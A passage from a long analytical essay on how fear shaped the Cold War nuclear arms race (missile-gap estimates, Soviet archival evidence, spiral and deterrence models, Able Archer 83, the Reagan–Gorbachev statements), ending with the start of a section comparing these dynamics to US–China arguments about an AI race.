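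The Air Force's response to new information is clearer evidence of motivated belief. When the expected Soviet tests and launch sites did not appear, the other agencies lowered their forecasts, but the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700 between February and August 1960.

The Strategic Air Command's intelligence staff expected even more missiles. One of its leaders, George Keegan, had trained in an advisory group. Kaplan describes the group's job as imagining horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then looking for evidence of them. This method gave analysts no way to find out they were wrong, although they do need to imagine unlikely dangers.

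Kaplan also thinks the Air Force chose among remedies according to its interests. It accepted dispersal and airborne alert, which required more bases and wore out bombers that it could then replace. It resisted putting the bombers in hardened shelters, which might have made those programmes less necessary. Officers also had practical objections to the shelters, including a cost of perhaps $10 billion, so the pattern suggests self-interest but doesn't prove it.

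The low estimates of Soviet missiles were closer to the truth, but the head of naval intelligence arrived at his partly because he underrated Soviet scientists. According to Kaplan, he had worked at an American nuclear laboratory and for years refused to believe that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb.

CIA analysts had ambitions too. Kaplan told the Kennedy Library audience that they had no vested interest in disproving the two gaps. In his book, however, he describes them as eager to break into military estimates, which had belonged to the services, and says that challenging the Air Force was the best way to do it. This ambition could make estimates more accurate, because the analysts stood to gain by catching the Air Force's mistakes. They had solid evidence: from tail numbers on Soviet Bison bombers, they worked out that the factory built them in batches of five, while the Air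 Force had assumed ten.

The CIA could also be alarming when it asked for money. Gerald Ford, who sat on the House subcommittee that funded it, recalled in 1993 that Allen Dulles and his colleagues would "paint the most scary picture possible". Ford was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, but he was a Republican with no obvious reason to help Kennedy's case.

People who did not share an interested party's motives could still repeat its estimates in good faith. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving the national estimates to contractors, including RAND. RAND's researchers received only Air Force figures, or still higher ones from the Strategic Air Command. To be careful, they tested their conclusions against an attack with only 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies expected just 50.

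### The British comparison

British intelligence offers the best available test of these explanations. Between 1957 and 1961, its analysts had raw evidence very similar, perhaps identical, to the Americans', but they had no American missile programme to justify and no part in the 1960 election. They estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than the Americans did, as one would expect if American interests had pushed the American estimates up.

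But for most of the period the British did poorly at estimating medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the ones that could reach Britain, even though they were removed from American budget fights. The best explanation for both results is that analysts in London shared one set of assumptions about the Soviet Union, analysts in Washington shared another, and both establishments were slow to revise their views. On that explanation, the errors were honest, even when they suited somebody's budget.

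The test is imperfect because Britain had its own interests. It was developing a medium-range missile, Blue Streak, until 1960, and its bombers were within reach of Soviet medium-range missiles. British analysts may have been more detached about ICBMs partly because those mainly threatened the United States.

### The Soviet design bureaus

Soviet leaders faced no contested elections and had no private contractors, but the bureaus that designed their missiles still competed for work. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, military, industrial and political leaders argued so bitterly over the choice of the next generation of ICBMs that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". The leadership approved three missiles with MIRVs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, although the SS-17 and SS-19 were rival designs for much the same job. Podvig concludes that it chose these three largely to satisfy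 the design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos.

American analysts saw the results but not the bargain behind them. They wrote in their estimate for 1977 that reaching rough equality with the United States had brought no "observable reduction in the trend and vigor of the Soviet program", and took this as a sign of Soviet ambition. Podvig attributes the steady pace mainly to the inertia of the arms industry, which nothing was in place to restrain. He does not show that the designers exaggerated the American threat to win their contracts. The designers may not have needed to, since a leadership that already wanted more warheads could avoid conflict among its design bureaus by approving all three missiles.

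## What Soviet records showed after 1991, and two models of the arms race

Until 1991, Western analysts had to guess why Soviet leaders wanted more warheads. Many of their guesses followed one of two models of conflict that Robert Jervis set out in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the early 1990s, former Soviet officers and officials gave long interviews to American researchers, and Soviet defence papers later reached an archive in California. This is strong evidence against the view that Moscow was planning a first strike, but it does not fit either model neatly.

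### The spiral and deterrence models

In the spiral model, a government threatens its rival or builds more weapons because it believes this will make the rival behave better. The rival becomes afraid and arms as well. The first government decides that it was too mild and adds pressure, and two countries with only minor differences can end up close to war. In the deterrence model, the harmful mistake is a concession. An expansionist rival takes it as a sign of weakness, demands more, and may ignore a serious warning later. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note on Jervis's book, concludes that conciliation is safer than threats under the spiral model and more dangerous under the deterrence model.

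A simple game shows why the advice differs. The United States and the Soviet Union each choose whether to build more missiles or hold back, and each ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The American rank comes first in each cell.

| Spiral model | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

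| Deterrence model | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States builds | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |

The United States ranks the outcomes the same way in both tables. Suppose Washington chooses first and Moscow sees that choice. In the spiral model, Moscow's best reply is to copy Washington, so the United States gets 4 by holding back and only 2 by building. In the deterrence model, Moscow's best reply is to build if Washington holds back and to hold back if Washington builds, so the United States gets 1 by holding back and 3 by building.

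The first set of Soviet preferences comes from the Stag Hunt, a game Jervis used, in which hunters can trap a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a rabbit. The second comes from Chicken, in which open conflict is the worst result for everyone. According to *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, many deterrence theorists treat Chicken as the basic model of relations between nuclear powers.

Even in the spiral model, holding back is risky if Washington has to choose without knowing what Moscow will do. If we treat the ranks as scores, holding back is the better choice only when the chance that Moscow will do the same is above one half. If being caught with too few missiles scores −5 instead of 1, the chance has to be above seven in eight. Jervis argued in his 1978 article that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. Two governments can therefore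 enter an arms race without either misjudging the other, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model.

### Why a missile count cannot decide between them

The Soviet Union may build missiles under either model. In the spiral model it builds because it expects the United States to build, and in the deterrence model because it expects the United States to hold back. An analyst who can count the missiles but does not know what Moscow expected cannot tell which model applies. Even a very large arsenal doesn't help much, because a government that wanted a wide margin of safety might buy as many missiles as one that was considering a first strike.

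Some other observations are more useful:

| What to look for | A state that mainly fears attack | A state that mainly wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to gain superiority | may pass it up, or stop once it feels safe | takes it |
| Spending on its missiles | puts survival first | puts accuracy against enemy missiles first |
| Restraint by its rival | holds back too | presses on |

None of these is conclusive. An aggressor also wants its missiles to survive. As Jervis wrote, "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests." And a frightened government may decide that only superiority will make it safe.

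### What former Soviet officers said

The largest set of interviews is in a study that Hines and colleagues at BDM, a defence contractor, completed for the Pentagon in September 1995. They interviewed General Staff officers, missile designers and Communist Party officials. Burr and Savranskaya published the study with a summary of its findings in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

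Almost everyone interviewed said he had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Satellite photographs of American missile fields were part of the reason. The silos had fairly weak covers and stood close to each other and to their launch control centres, so the Soviet high command concluded that the missiles were meant to be fired first. Paul Nitze had feared a Soviet attack because these same silos were exposed.

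The officers also said that the Soviet Union had wanted to have more ICBMs than the United States did. Team B would have expected this, but the officers gave a defensive reason for it. They thought Washington was determined to keep its lead, and that Moscow would face a "serious negative gap in capabilities" if it failed to overtake the United States. So even a Soviet drive for superiority does not settle which model is right.

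Soviet leaders did not think they could win a nuclear war, according to these witnesses. A 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the country would lose even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, a briefer told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. When officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?" Richard Pipes and his Team B colleagues had dismissed similar Soviet statements as propaganda for foreigners, but these discussions were private.

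The witnesses were less reassuring about pre-emption, which means attacking an enemy who seems about to attack. In the 1960s Grechko and other commanders wanted this option because they thought their missiles would not survive long enough to retaliate. Premier Alexei Kosygin would not even allow discussion of it. Pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The American war plan also had a pre-emptive option, for use on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack. Each side could plan to fire first and still honestly say that it did not intend to start a war, like Schelling's householder and burglar.

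According to Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), which was based on the same interviews, Soviet officers preferred a first strike on purely military grounds but were deeply pessimistic about carrying one out. They therefore prepared to launch on warning or to retaliate after an attack.

These are the memories of men who had lost the Cold War and had reasons to present themselves as defenders. They also disagreed about basic facts. The Soviet Union built special missiles that could transmit launch orders to its ICBMs if commanders could not. Several witnesses said this system had an automatic trigger, to be switched on in a crisis, but General Danilevich of the General Staff said the military had considered one and rejected it as too dangerous. Because senior insiders disagreed about whether the trigger existed, their accounts of Soviet leaders' intentions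 need support from documents.

### The "small civil war" and the move to retaliation

The best documents so far are the papers of Vitalii Kataev, now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. From 1974 to 1990 Kataev was a senior adviser in the part of the Communist Party that supervised the defence industry, and he kept copies of official papers and his own notes. He was also one of Hines's witnesses and helped arrange several of the other interviews, so the two sources are not entirely independent. But his papers include tables of missile tests and silos, which do not depend on anyone's memory as the interviews do.

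Podvig used the papers, Russian histories and his own interviews to study what the Soviet Union was trying to build. The "small civil war", from about 1969 to 1972, was a dispute over strategy as well as contractors. Soviet leaders could keep the exposed missiles of the 1960s or pay for missiles that could survive an attack and be fired in retaliation.

Soviet leaders chose a strategy of retaliation, using missiles with multiple warheads in stronger silos. According to the BDM interviews, Brezhnev relied heavily on the advice of Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who favoured arms control and better-protected ICBMs.

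A hypothetical example shows why this decision looked so threatening from Washington. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and expects 200 to survive an attack. If each missile carries one warhead, the country can retaliate with 200. If each carries six, it can retaliate with 1,200, but it can also strike first with 6,000 instead of 1,000. Even a planner who only wanted more warheads to survive an attack would have given the other side good reason to worry about its own silos.

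The rest of the programme is easier to interpret. Podvig found that the Soviet Union put a great deal of effort into keeping its missiles usable after a nuclear attack:

- In 1976 it began a programme to protect missiles, warheads and silos from radiation. Underground nuclear tests showed that the electronics were the weak point, and engineers spent years redesigning the guidance systems, although the tougher components worked less well.
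- It built a more automated command system, new warning radars and satellites to detect launches. The satellites entered full service in 1982.
- It kept trying to build mobile ICBMs despite repeated failures. It had planned to deploy about 260 of the first type, the SS-16, by 1985, but found the missile unsatisfactory and gave it up in SALT II. By 1990 it had 288 truck-mounted Topol missiles and 33 missiles on trains, together just under a quarter of its ICBMs.

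Engineers also improved the missiles' accuracy in the late 1970s, though by less than American analysts believed. They could have improved it much more with guided warheads, which steer towards the target as they fall. The Soviet Union was developing one and apparently considered deploying it between 1977 and 1979, but none of the missiles it deployed in those years carried one. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union would have been unlikely to cancel the project if it had been seeking a counterforce capability.

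That is a reasonable inference, though technical trouble or cost could also have ended the project. The mobile missiles are stronger evidence. The Soviet Union kept funding them despite a series of setbacks, and they added little to a first strike beyond protecting Soviet forces from retaliation. The Soviet record on survival versus accuracy looks much more like fear of attack than preparation for one.

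The evidence on superiority supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Khrushchev had already built far fewer ICBMs than he could have. During the "small civil war", planners set a ceiling of about 6,500 ICBM warheads, which they expected to reach by the early 1980s. In 1981 and 1982, American intelligence predicted about 10,000 by 1988, assuming Moscow would ignore the SALT II limits. The missiles listed in Podvig's table for 1988 carried about 6,500. The Soviet Union stopped roughly where it had planned to, but it also largely kept to SALT II, so nobody can say whether it would have stopped without a treaty.

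There is no clear test of how the Soviet Union responded to American restraint. The United States stopped adding ICBM silos in the late 1960s, and the Soviet Union overtook it, reaching more than 1,400 missiles by 1976. The missile counts alone fit the deterrence model, but the United States was also putting several warheads on many of its missiles. By the mid-1970s its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, so Soviet planners had little reason to regard the halt in silo construction as restraint.

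### Plans for Europe and gains in the Third World

Soviet forces in Europe looked much more aggressive. The General Staff believed the Soviet Union and its allies could win a war there with conventional weapons, and it prepared to attack rather than defend. After East German military papers became available in the early 1990s, some analysts concluded that the plans also called for a nuclear first strike. Hines and his colleagues replied that the exercises assumed NATO was already preparing to use nuclear weapons.

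Soviet calculations gave little support to the idea that a nuclear war in Europe could be useful. One model predicted that if the two sides used only a fifth of the nuclear weapons in the region, contamination would make further military operations impossible. The Kremlin still ordered plans for using these weapons, but officers never worked them out in detail.

In his 2001 article, Jervis wrote that the Soviet archives had revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. The Soviet plans were to attack after war had begun, but NATO could not safely rely on that. Jervis still held Soviet leaders responsible for much of the alarm. They needed a large army to control Eastern Europe, but they built a larger one than they needed and arranged it for attack. The United States responded by adding nuclear forces and options, which then threatened the Soviet Union. Few civilian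 leaders in Moscow knew much about the army's plans, and Brezhnev avoided challenging the military.

Hines had seen Western readers mistake such plans for intentions. As a government analyst in the early 1980s, he stressed Soviet preparations for conventional war to correct the belief that Soviet officers would use nuclear weapons almost casually. Some officials in Washington took him to mean that the Soviet Union was getting ready to invade, which he did not believe.

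The deterrence model is strongest outside Europe. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Khrushchev pressed Kennedy hard when he thought the new president was weak and inexperienced. In 1967 the Soviet leadership adopted a memorandum by Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko that called it "impossible" for Washington to stop the spread of communism. Soviet leaders usually took advantage of local conflicts in the Third World rather than starting them, and many regretted the damage to relations with the United States. But they welcomed the gains, and an American promise to leave things as they were would not have satisfied them.

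### How well founded Soviet fears were

The spiral model usually assumes that each side misreads the other's defensive measures, but some recent historical work suggests that Soviet officers were right to worry about their ability to retaliate. Brendan Green and Austin Long have argued that American intelligence became good at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that Soviet leaders doubted whether enough of their forces would survive. If so, to reassure Moscow, Washington would have had to give up weapons and methods that it thought might save American lives in a war, not just explain its intentions.

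In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green asks why the two countries kept competing between 1969 and 1979, when both already had enough weapons to retaliate. According to H-Diplo's discussion of the book, the standard theory holds that further competition was useless by then. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* finds Green's answer compelling and doubts that policymakers' foolishness can explain so much. In the *Book Review Roundtable* on the book, Sagan wants more weight given to military organisations and bureaucracies, and Sarkar to the American defence industry.

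According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), American negotiators used the idea of "strategic stability" in the START talks to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union, and the 1991 treaty reflected Washington's version of the idea rather than Moscow's. This makes Soviet suspicion more reasonable, but it is weak evidence about Soviet aims, because a government with good reason to fear an American attack could still have been trying to expand.

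### The part played by inertia

A third explanation attributes the arms race to pressures within each country. In the BDM interviews, former Soviet officials said the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for and kept producing obsolete ones. When someone proposed cutting missiles, industry officials objected that workers would lose their jobs. Dmitry Ustinov, who had spent his career running arms production, became defence minister in 1976. General Makhmut Gareev said that with this appointment the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

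If this is right, neither payoff table describes Soviet decisions about quantity. Moscow would have built whether or not Washington did, and neither threats nor reassurance from the United States would have stopped it. Hines concluded that Soviet nuclear programmes responded relatively little to American actions, and that errors in American estimates therefore had little effect on the arms race. He thought the errors were still dangerous because they could have misled a president in a crisis.

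The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of the agency's Soviet analysis, puts more weight on interaction. It criticises American estimates of Soviet forces for overlooking how much American policy could shape those forces. The two views can be reconciled if American actions influenced what Soviet leaders wanted their weapons to do, such as survive an attack, while the industry had more say over how many it built. The mobile missiles and the rival ICBM designs fit this division fairly well.

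Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the BDM study, doubted that industrialists had set the size of Soviet forces. His doubts deserve attention because many of the witnesses were officers who had fought the industry over budgets and had reason to blame it. The steady output of the missile factories supports Podvig's similar view of industry's role, but inertia cannot explain why Soviet leaders first decided they needed to match the United States, or why they spent so much on missiles that could survive an attack.

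### Jervis's later doubts

Jervis did more than anyone to bring the security dilemma into the study of the arms race, but in 2001 he concluded that it could not explain the Cold War as a whole. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that this "stunned" him. In a simple security dilemma, both sides would accept the status quo if they felt safe. Jervis thought American leaders would gladly have kept the status quo after 1945, while Soviet leaders expected and wanted the world to move towards communism. He called the root of the conflict "a clash of social systems" and doubted that even the best diplomacy could have ended it before the Soviet Union changed.

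Jervis did not put all the blame on Moscow. American leaders were mainly afraid, but they believed they could be safe only by reducing Soviet influence everywhere, which in practice was hard to distinguish from expansion. He called this kind of situation a "deep" security dilemma, in which the two sides might be willing to settle for safety but cannot find an arrangement that makes both feel safe.

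He was more willing to apply the idea to nuclear weapons, at least from the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could retaliate after an American attack. He argued that from then on "nightmares of inferiority" drove both governments more than any hope of gain, and that more empathy and ingenuity could have moved them towards arms limits. The records that Podvig published seven years later support this argument. The Soviet Union could be opportunistic in Africa and frightened about its missile silos at the same time, so its expansion abroad was not good evidence that Moscow was planning a first strike.

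## When fear led to restraint and when to buildup

Fear of nuclear war tended to produce restraint when leaders worried about a war that neither side intended and could take a step that left both countries safer. Fear of what the other side was building usually produced more weapons. The clearest change of direction came between 1983 and 1985, when Ronald Reagan, after two years of rearming, began to talk about nuclear war as a common enemy and then agreed with Mikhail Gorbachev that nobody could win one.

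### The Soviet watch for a first strike

In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a programme to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study by Fischer, calls it RYAN, an acronym from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, worked on it with East Germany's Ministry of State Security. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published the ministry's files in translation in *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

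The warning signs the KGB planned to watch for included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, museums moving their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. Most of these could have innocent causes. KGB posts abroad also had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, so the reports reaching Moscow could become more frightening even if nobody who handled them had become more convinced of the danger.

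Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that in 1983 RYAN was still mainly a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. The KGB sent preliminary instructions to some foreign posts only that February, and did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, thought RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB when RYAN began and became Soviet leader in November 1982, did not expect a deliberate attack either. In July 1981 he told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought Washington wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. In June 1983 he warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war could happen "through miscalculation", and called this danger a "common foe".

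### How close Able Archer came to war

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and NATO eventually launched an all-out nuclear attack. NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version used new message formats and simulated each step from normal readiness to general alert, according to a British report from March 1984 quoted by the National Security Archive (2025).

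The story that this nearly caused a war comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November, which no one has found, reporting an alert at American bases, and said Moscow feared the countdown to an attack might have begun.

Better evidence comes from Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe. The Office of the Historian published his 1989 memorandum on the exercise, then removed it from the official history after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. Perroots wrote that on 2 November Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and have it ready within 30 minutes. If the order applied to the whole force, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

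Perroots saw the report on 5 November and advised his commander to watch the situation but not to raise the American alert. A month later another report described an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this earlier.

His memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In the 1970s the board had pushed for Team B and accused the intelligence agencies of underrating Soviet ambition. After more than 75 interviews, it concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It said the agencies had underrated Soviet fear, and it criticised two 1984 estimates for confidently dismissing Soviet talk of war as propaganda.

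Miles disagrees, relying mainly on Eastern European records and interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew the script in advance and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo met on 15 November and discussed only domestic matters. It had held an emergency meeting in September, the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, so it did meet quickly in a crisis.

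One of his arguments is weaker. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. But elsewhere he dates the nuclear phase to 7–11 November, and Perroots recalled photographs from about 9 November that showed fully armed Soviet fighters still on alert.

Miles has strong evidence that Soviet political leaders did not expect an attack, Perroots has good evidence that some air units prepared for one, and both can be right. The National Security Archive (2018) takes the war scare seriously. It finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but thinks the risk of miscalculation had grown. If Perroots had recommended arming American aircraft, Soviet commanders would have seen real preparations during a simulated war, and might have armed more of their own aircraft.

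### Reagan's change of tone

On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November, according to the Reagan Foundation's notes to the diary. Two days before it aired, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to say that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

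In the same entry, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack them. He also described a briefing on American plans for nuclear war as "a most sobering experience". The next day his advisers discussed the need for a speech on relations with Moscow, and Jack Matlock, the White House Soviet specialist, began drafting it that month.

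In his speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan warned that a nuclear conflict "could well be mankind's last" and called war, poverty and disease common enemies of the United States and the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1984). He pointed to American proposals for advance notice of missile tests and major exercises, and for better communications, including the hotline. But he also said that American rearmament had made the world safer, and that people who saw a greater danger of conflict were "profoundly mistaken". According to the Office of the Historian, he wrote that evening that the speech was meant to counter Soviet propaganda while holding the door open to the Soviet Union. The Soviet news agency dismissed the speech as propaganda.

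Robert McFarlane, by then the national security adviser, later denied that the war scare had caused this change. He said Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and had dismissed Soviet alarm as either strange paranoia or an act. The National Security Archive thinks the diary contradicts McFarlane. The diary shows that Reagan wanted to answer Soviet fears, but not that they changed his policy. Able Archer itself is an unlikely cause, because the report on the 4th Air Army reached Perroots only in December and Gordievsky's fuller account came in 1985. Soviet warnings of war throughout 1983 may have affected the timing and tone of a change that Reagan already had in mind.

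### The Geneva statement

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised not to seek military superiority. That promise addressed each government's fear that the other was seeking it. Reagan had made the statement about nuclear war before. In a speech reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he said he had repeated it many times and expressed hope for a reliable missile defence.

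The statement did not limit any weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Gorbachev emphasised its anti-war language at home, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory because he had not given up SDI. They also agreed in principle on halving their strategic arms and on an interim deal on medium-range missiles. The sentence about nuclear war appeared again in December 1987, when they signed the INF Treaty (*Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, Los Angeles Times). Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung), eight months before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

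### The episodes compared

| Episode | What did people fear? | What would have reduced the fear? | Could evidence about the rival dispel it? | Did the remedy make the rival less safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap | a larger Soviet bomber fleet | a better count, or protected bases | yes | yes, more B-52s |
| Gaither Report | a surprise attack on American bombers | dispersal and a faster alert | partly; the bases really were exposed | the alert only a little, more missiles yes |
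| Missile gap | a Soviet lead in ICBMs | a count of launchers | yes | yes, 1,000 Minutemen |
| Cuba: agreements of 1963 | a war neither leader wanted | quick communication and joint limits | no | no |
| Cuba: Soviet buildup | another defeat by a stronger rival | a smaller American lead | no; the lead was real | yes, many more ICBMs |
| Team B | a Soviet plan to win a nuclear war | knowledge of Soviet aims | in principle, but the panel discounted it | yes, where it helped the case for new weapons |
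| Window of vulnerability | the loss of the Minuteman force | missiles that could survive | partly; Soviet accuracy was lower than feared | yes, the MX and Trident II |
| SS-20 | Soviet pressure on Western Europe | limits on both sides' missiles | no; the missiles were real | yes, until the INF Treaty |
| SDI | Soviet missiles, and mutual vulnerability itself | a working defence, or abolition | no | yes, in Soviet eyes |
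| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1983–1985 | an accidental or unwinnable war | communication and deep cuts | only partly | no, but both kept their weapons programmes |

The bomber gap and the missile gap are the clearest examples of fear leading to buildup. In each case, Americans feared a Soviet lead that better intelligence later disproved, and the weapons they bought in the meantime gave Soviet leaders more to fear. The Kennedy administration still built the Minuteman missiles after learning in 1961 that there was no missile gap.

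Learning more about the rival does less to prevent an accident. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his conclusion. Miles takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders were not expecting an attack. It also shows that a government can receive a warning of nuclear attack even when its rival has done nothing. Reliable warning systems and more time to decide reduce the danger from false alarms.

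Several cases do not fit the pattern. The Cuban crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to cooperate, but it also gave Soviet advocates of more missiles an argument they used for years. Reagan's SDI came partly from his horror of mutual destruction, but Moscow saw it as a threat. The SS-20 dispute began with Helmut Schmidt's fear of Soviet pressure but ended in a treaty that abolished the missiles.

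How a government responded to its fear therefore mattered more than what it feared. Putting bombers on alert protected them without greatly endangering Soviet forces, while a partial missile shield could threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, even if its supporters only wanted to save lives. This conclusion depends on a few cases and on judgments made in hindsight. Statements made before a treaty, like Andropov's to Harriman, are better evidence of shared fear than speeches at its signing, because knowing that a treaty followed makes it easy to assume the fear was shared.

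### Whose survival is at stake

Securitization theorists study how an issue becomes a matter of survival. They argue that people construct threats partly by describing them in the language of security, as E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* explains. If an audience accepts that an issue is a matter of survival, it may support measures it would otherwise reject.

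The theory at first focused on states and other political groups, and their friendships and rivalries. Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, added the idea of macrosecuritisation to cover security claims on a larger scale, up to the whole international system. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a policy framework centred on humanity's survival. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, argues that rival great powers have shaped thinking about national security in ways that justify deterrence and obscure this alternative.

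Opponents of nuclear weapons could treat the destruction of Lawrence in *The Day After* as a warning to everyone, while Reagan used it to support American deterrence. After the Geneva summit, the Soviet legislature declared that mankind faced a choice between survival and "the threat of destruction", in a resolution translated in a DTIC document. The resolution also promoted the Soviet side by describing Gorbachev as carrying out the country's "peaceloving foreign policy" at the summit.

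In the subtitle of *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a related worry about whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". SDI shows why the question matters, because Reagan offered to free the world from nuclear weapons with a system the United States would develop.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has failed so far. This is right if success means that the nuclear powers put humanity's survival ahead of their own deterrents, but too harsh if smaller steps count, since the test ban and the INF Treaty were real limits. The theory is also better at explaining how leaders win support than at judging whether they are right, which depends on facts such as the Soviet Union having few bombers in 1956 and many missiles in 1983.

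### Other explanations for restraint

Some agreements credited to fear of a shared catastrophe may have had other causes. Rough equality in weapons helps explain the agreements of 1972, because Moscow would not negotiate seriously while it had the weaker arsenal. But the two countries signed the test ban in 1963, when the United States had a huge lead, and new alarm about Soviet missiles arose in the late 1970s, when the two sides were nearly equal. Reagan argued in January 1984 that restored American strength made talks possible. Yet the Soviet delegation had walked out of the missile talks two months earlier, as the new American missiles arrived in Europe.

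Cost gives governments a reason to want arms limits, but it does not explain the timing well. By the early 1980s the Soviet economy was slowing, yet the Soviet Union kept adding SS-20s. A government can also save money without reaching an agreement, as Khrushchev did around 1960 by building few ICBMs.

Satellites made some agreements possible by letting each side count the other's launchers. Satellites influenced what negotiators limited more than whether they wanted limits. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and the test ban left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. By 1987 both governments wanted an agreement enough to let foreign inspectors watch them destroy missiles.

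A change of leader is the strongest rival explanation for the INF Treaty, since Gorbachev accepted terms his predecessors had refused. But it does not explain the restraint of 1963, when Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in office throughout the crisis, or Reagan's speech of January 1984, when Andropov was still in power. A new leader was also not enough to produce an agreement, since Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, both took office during the arms dispute of the early 1980s and neither reached one with Reagan. Gorbachev shared Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and was willing to overrule his own military to get a treaty.

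## Rival and shared danger in arguments about AI, 2017–2026

Public arguments about advanced AI draw on the same two fears. Some people mainly fear that China will build the most powerful systems before the United States does. Others fear that whoever builds them will lose control of them. Some leaders of AI companies have both fears, and want both to stay ahead of China and to slow down.

Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI.

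### Fear of falling behind China

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. American officials later used similar language. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Donald Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

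All of this is fear of a rival, and the natural remedy is a stronger American programme. It is less clear what China could do with a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and he calls the case that such a lead would gravely endanger the United States "more asserted than demonstrated". In 1960 American analysts could at least estimate how many Soviet missiles it would take to cripple the bomber bases, but it is much harder to estimate how many months of lead in AI would be dangerous.

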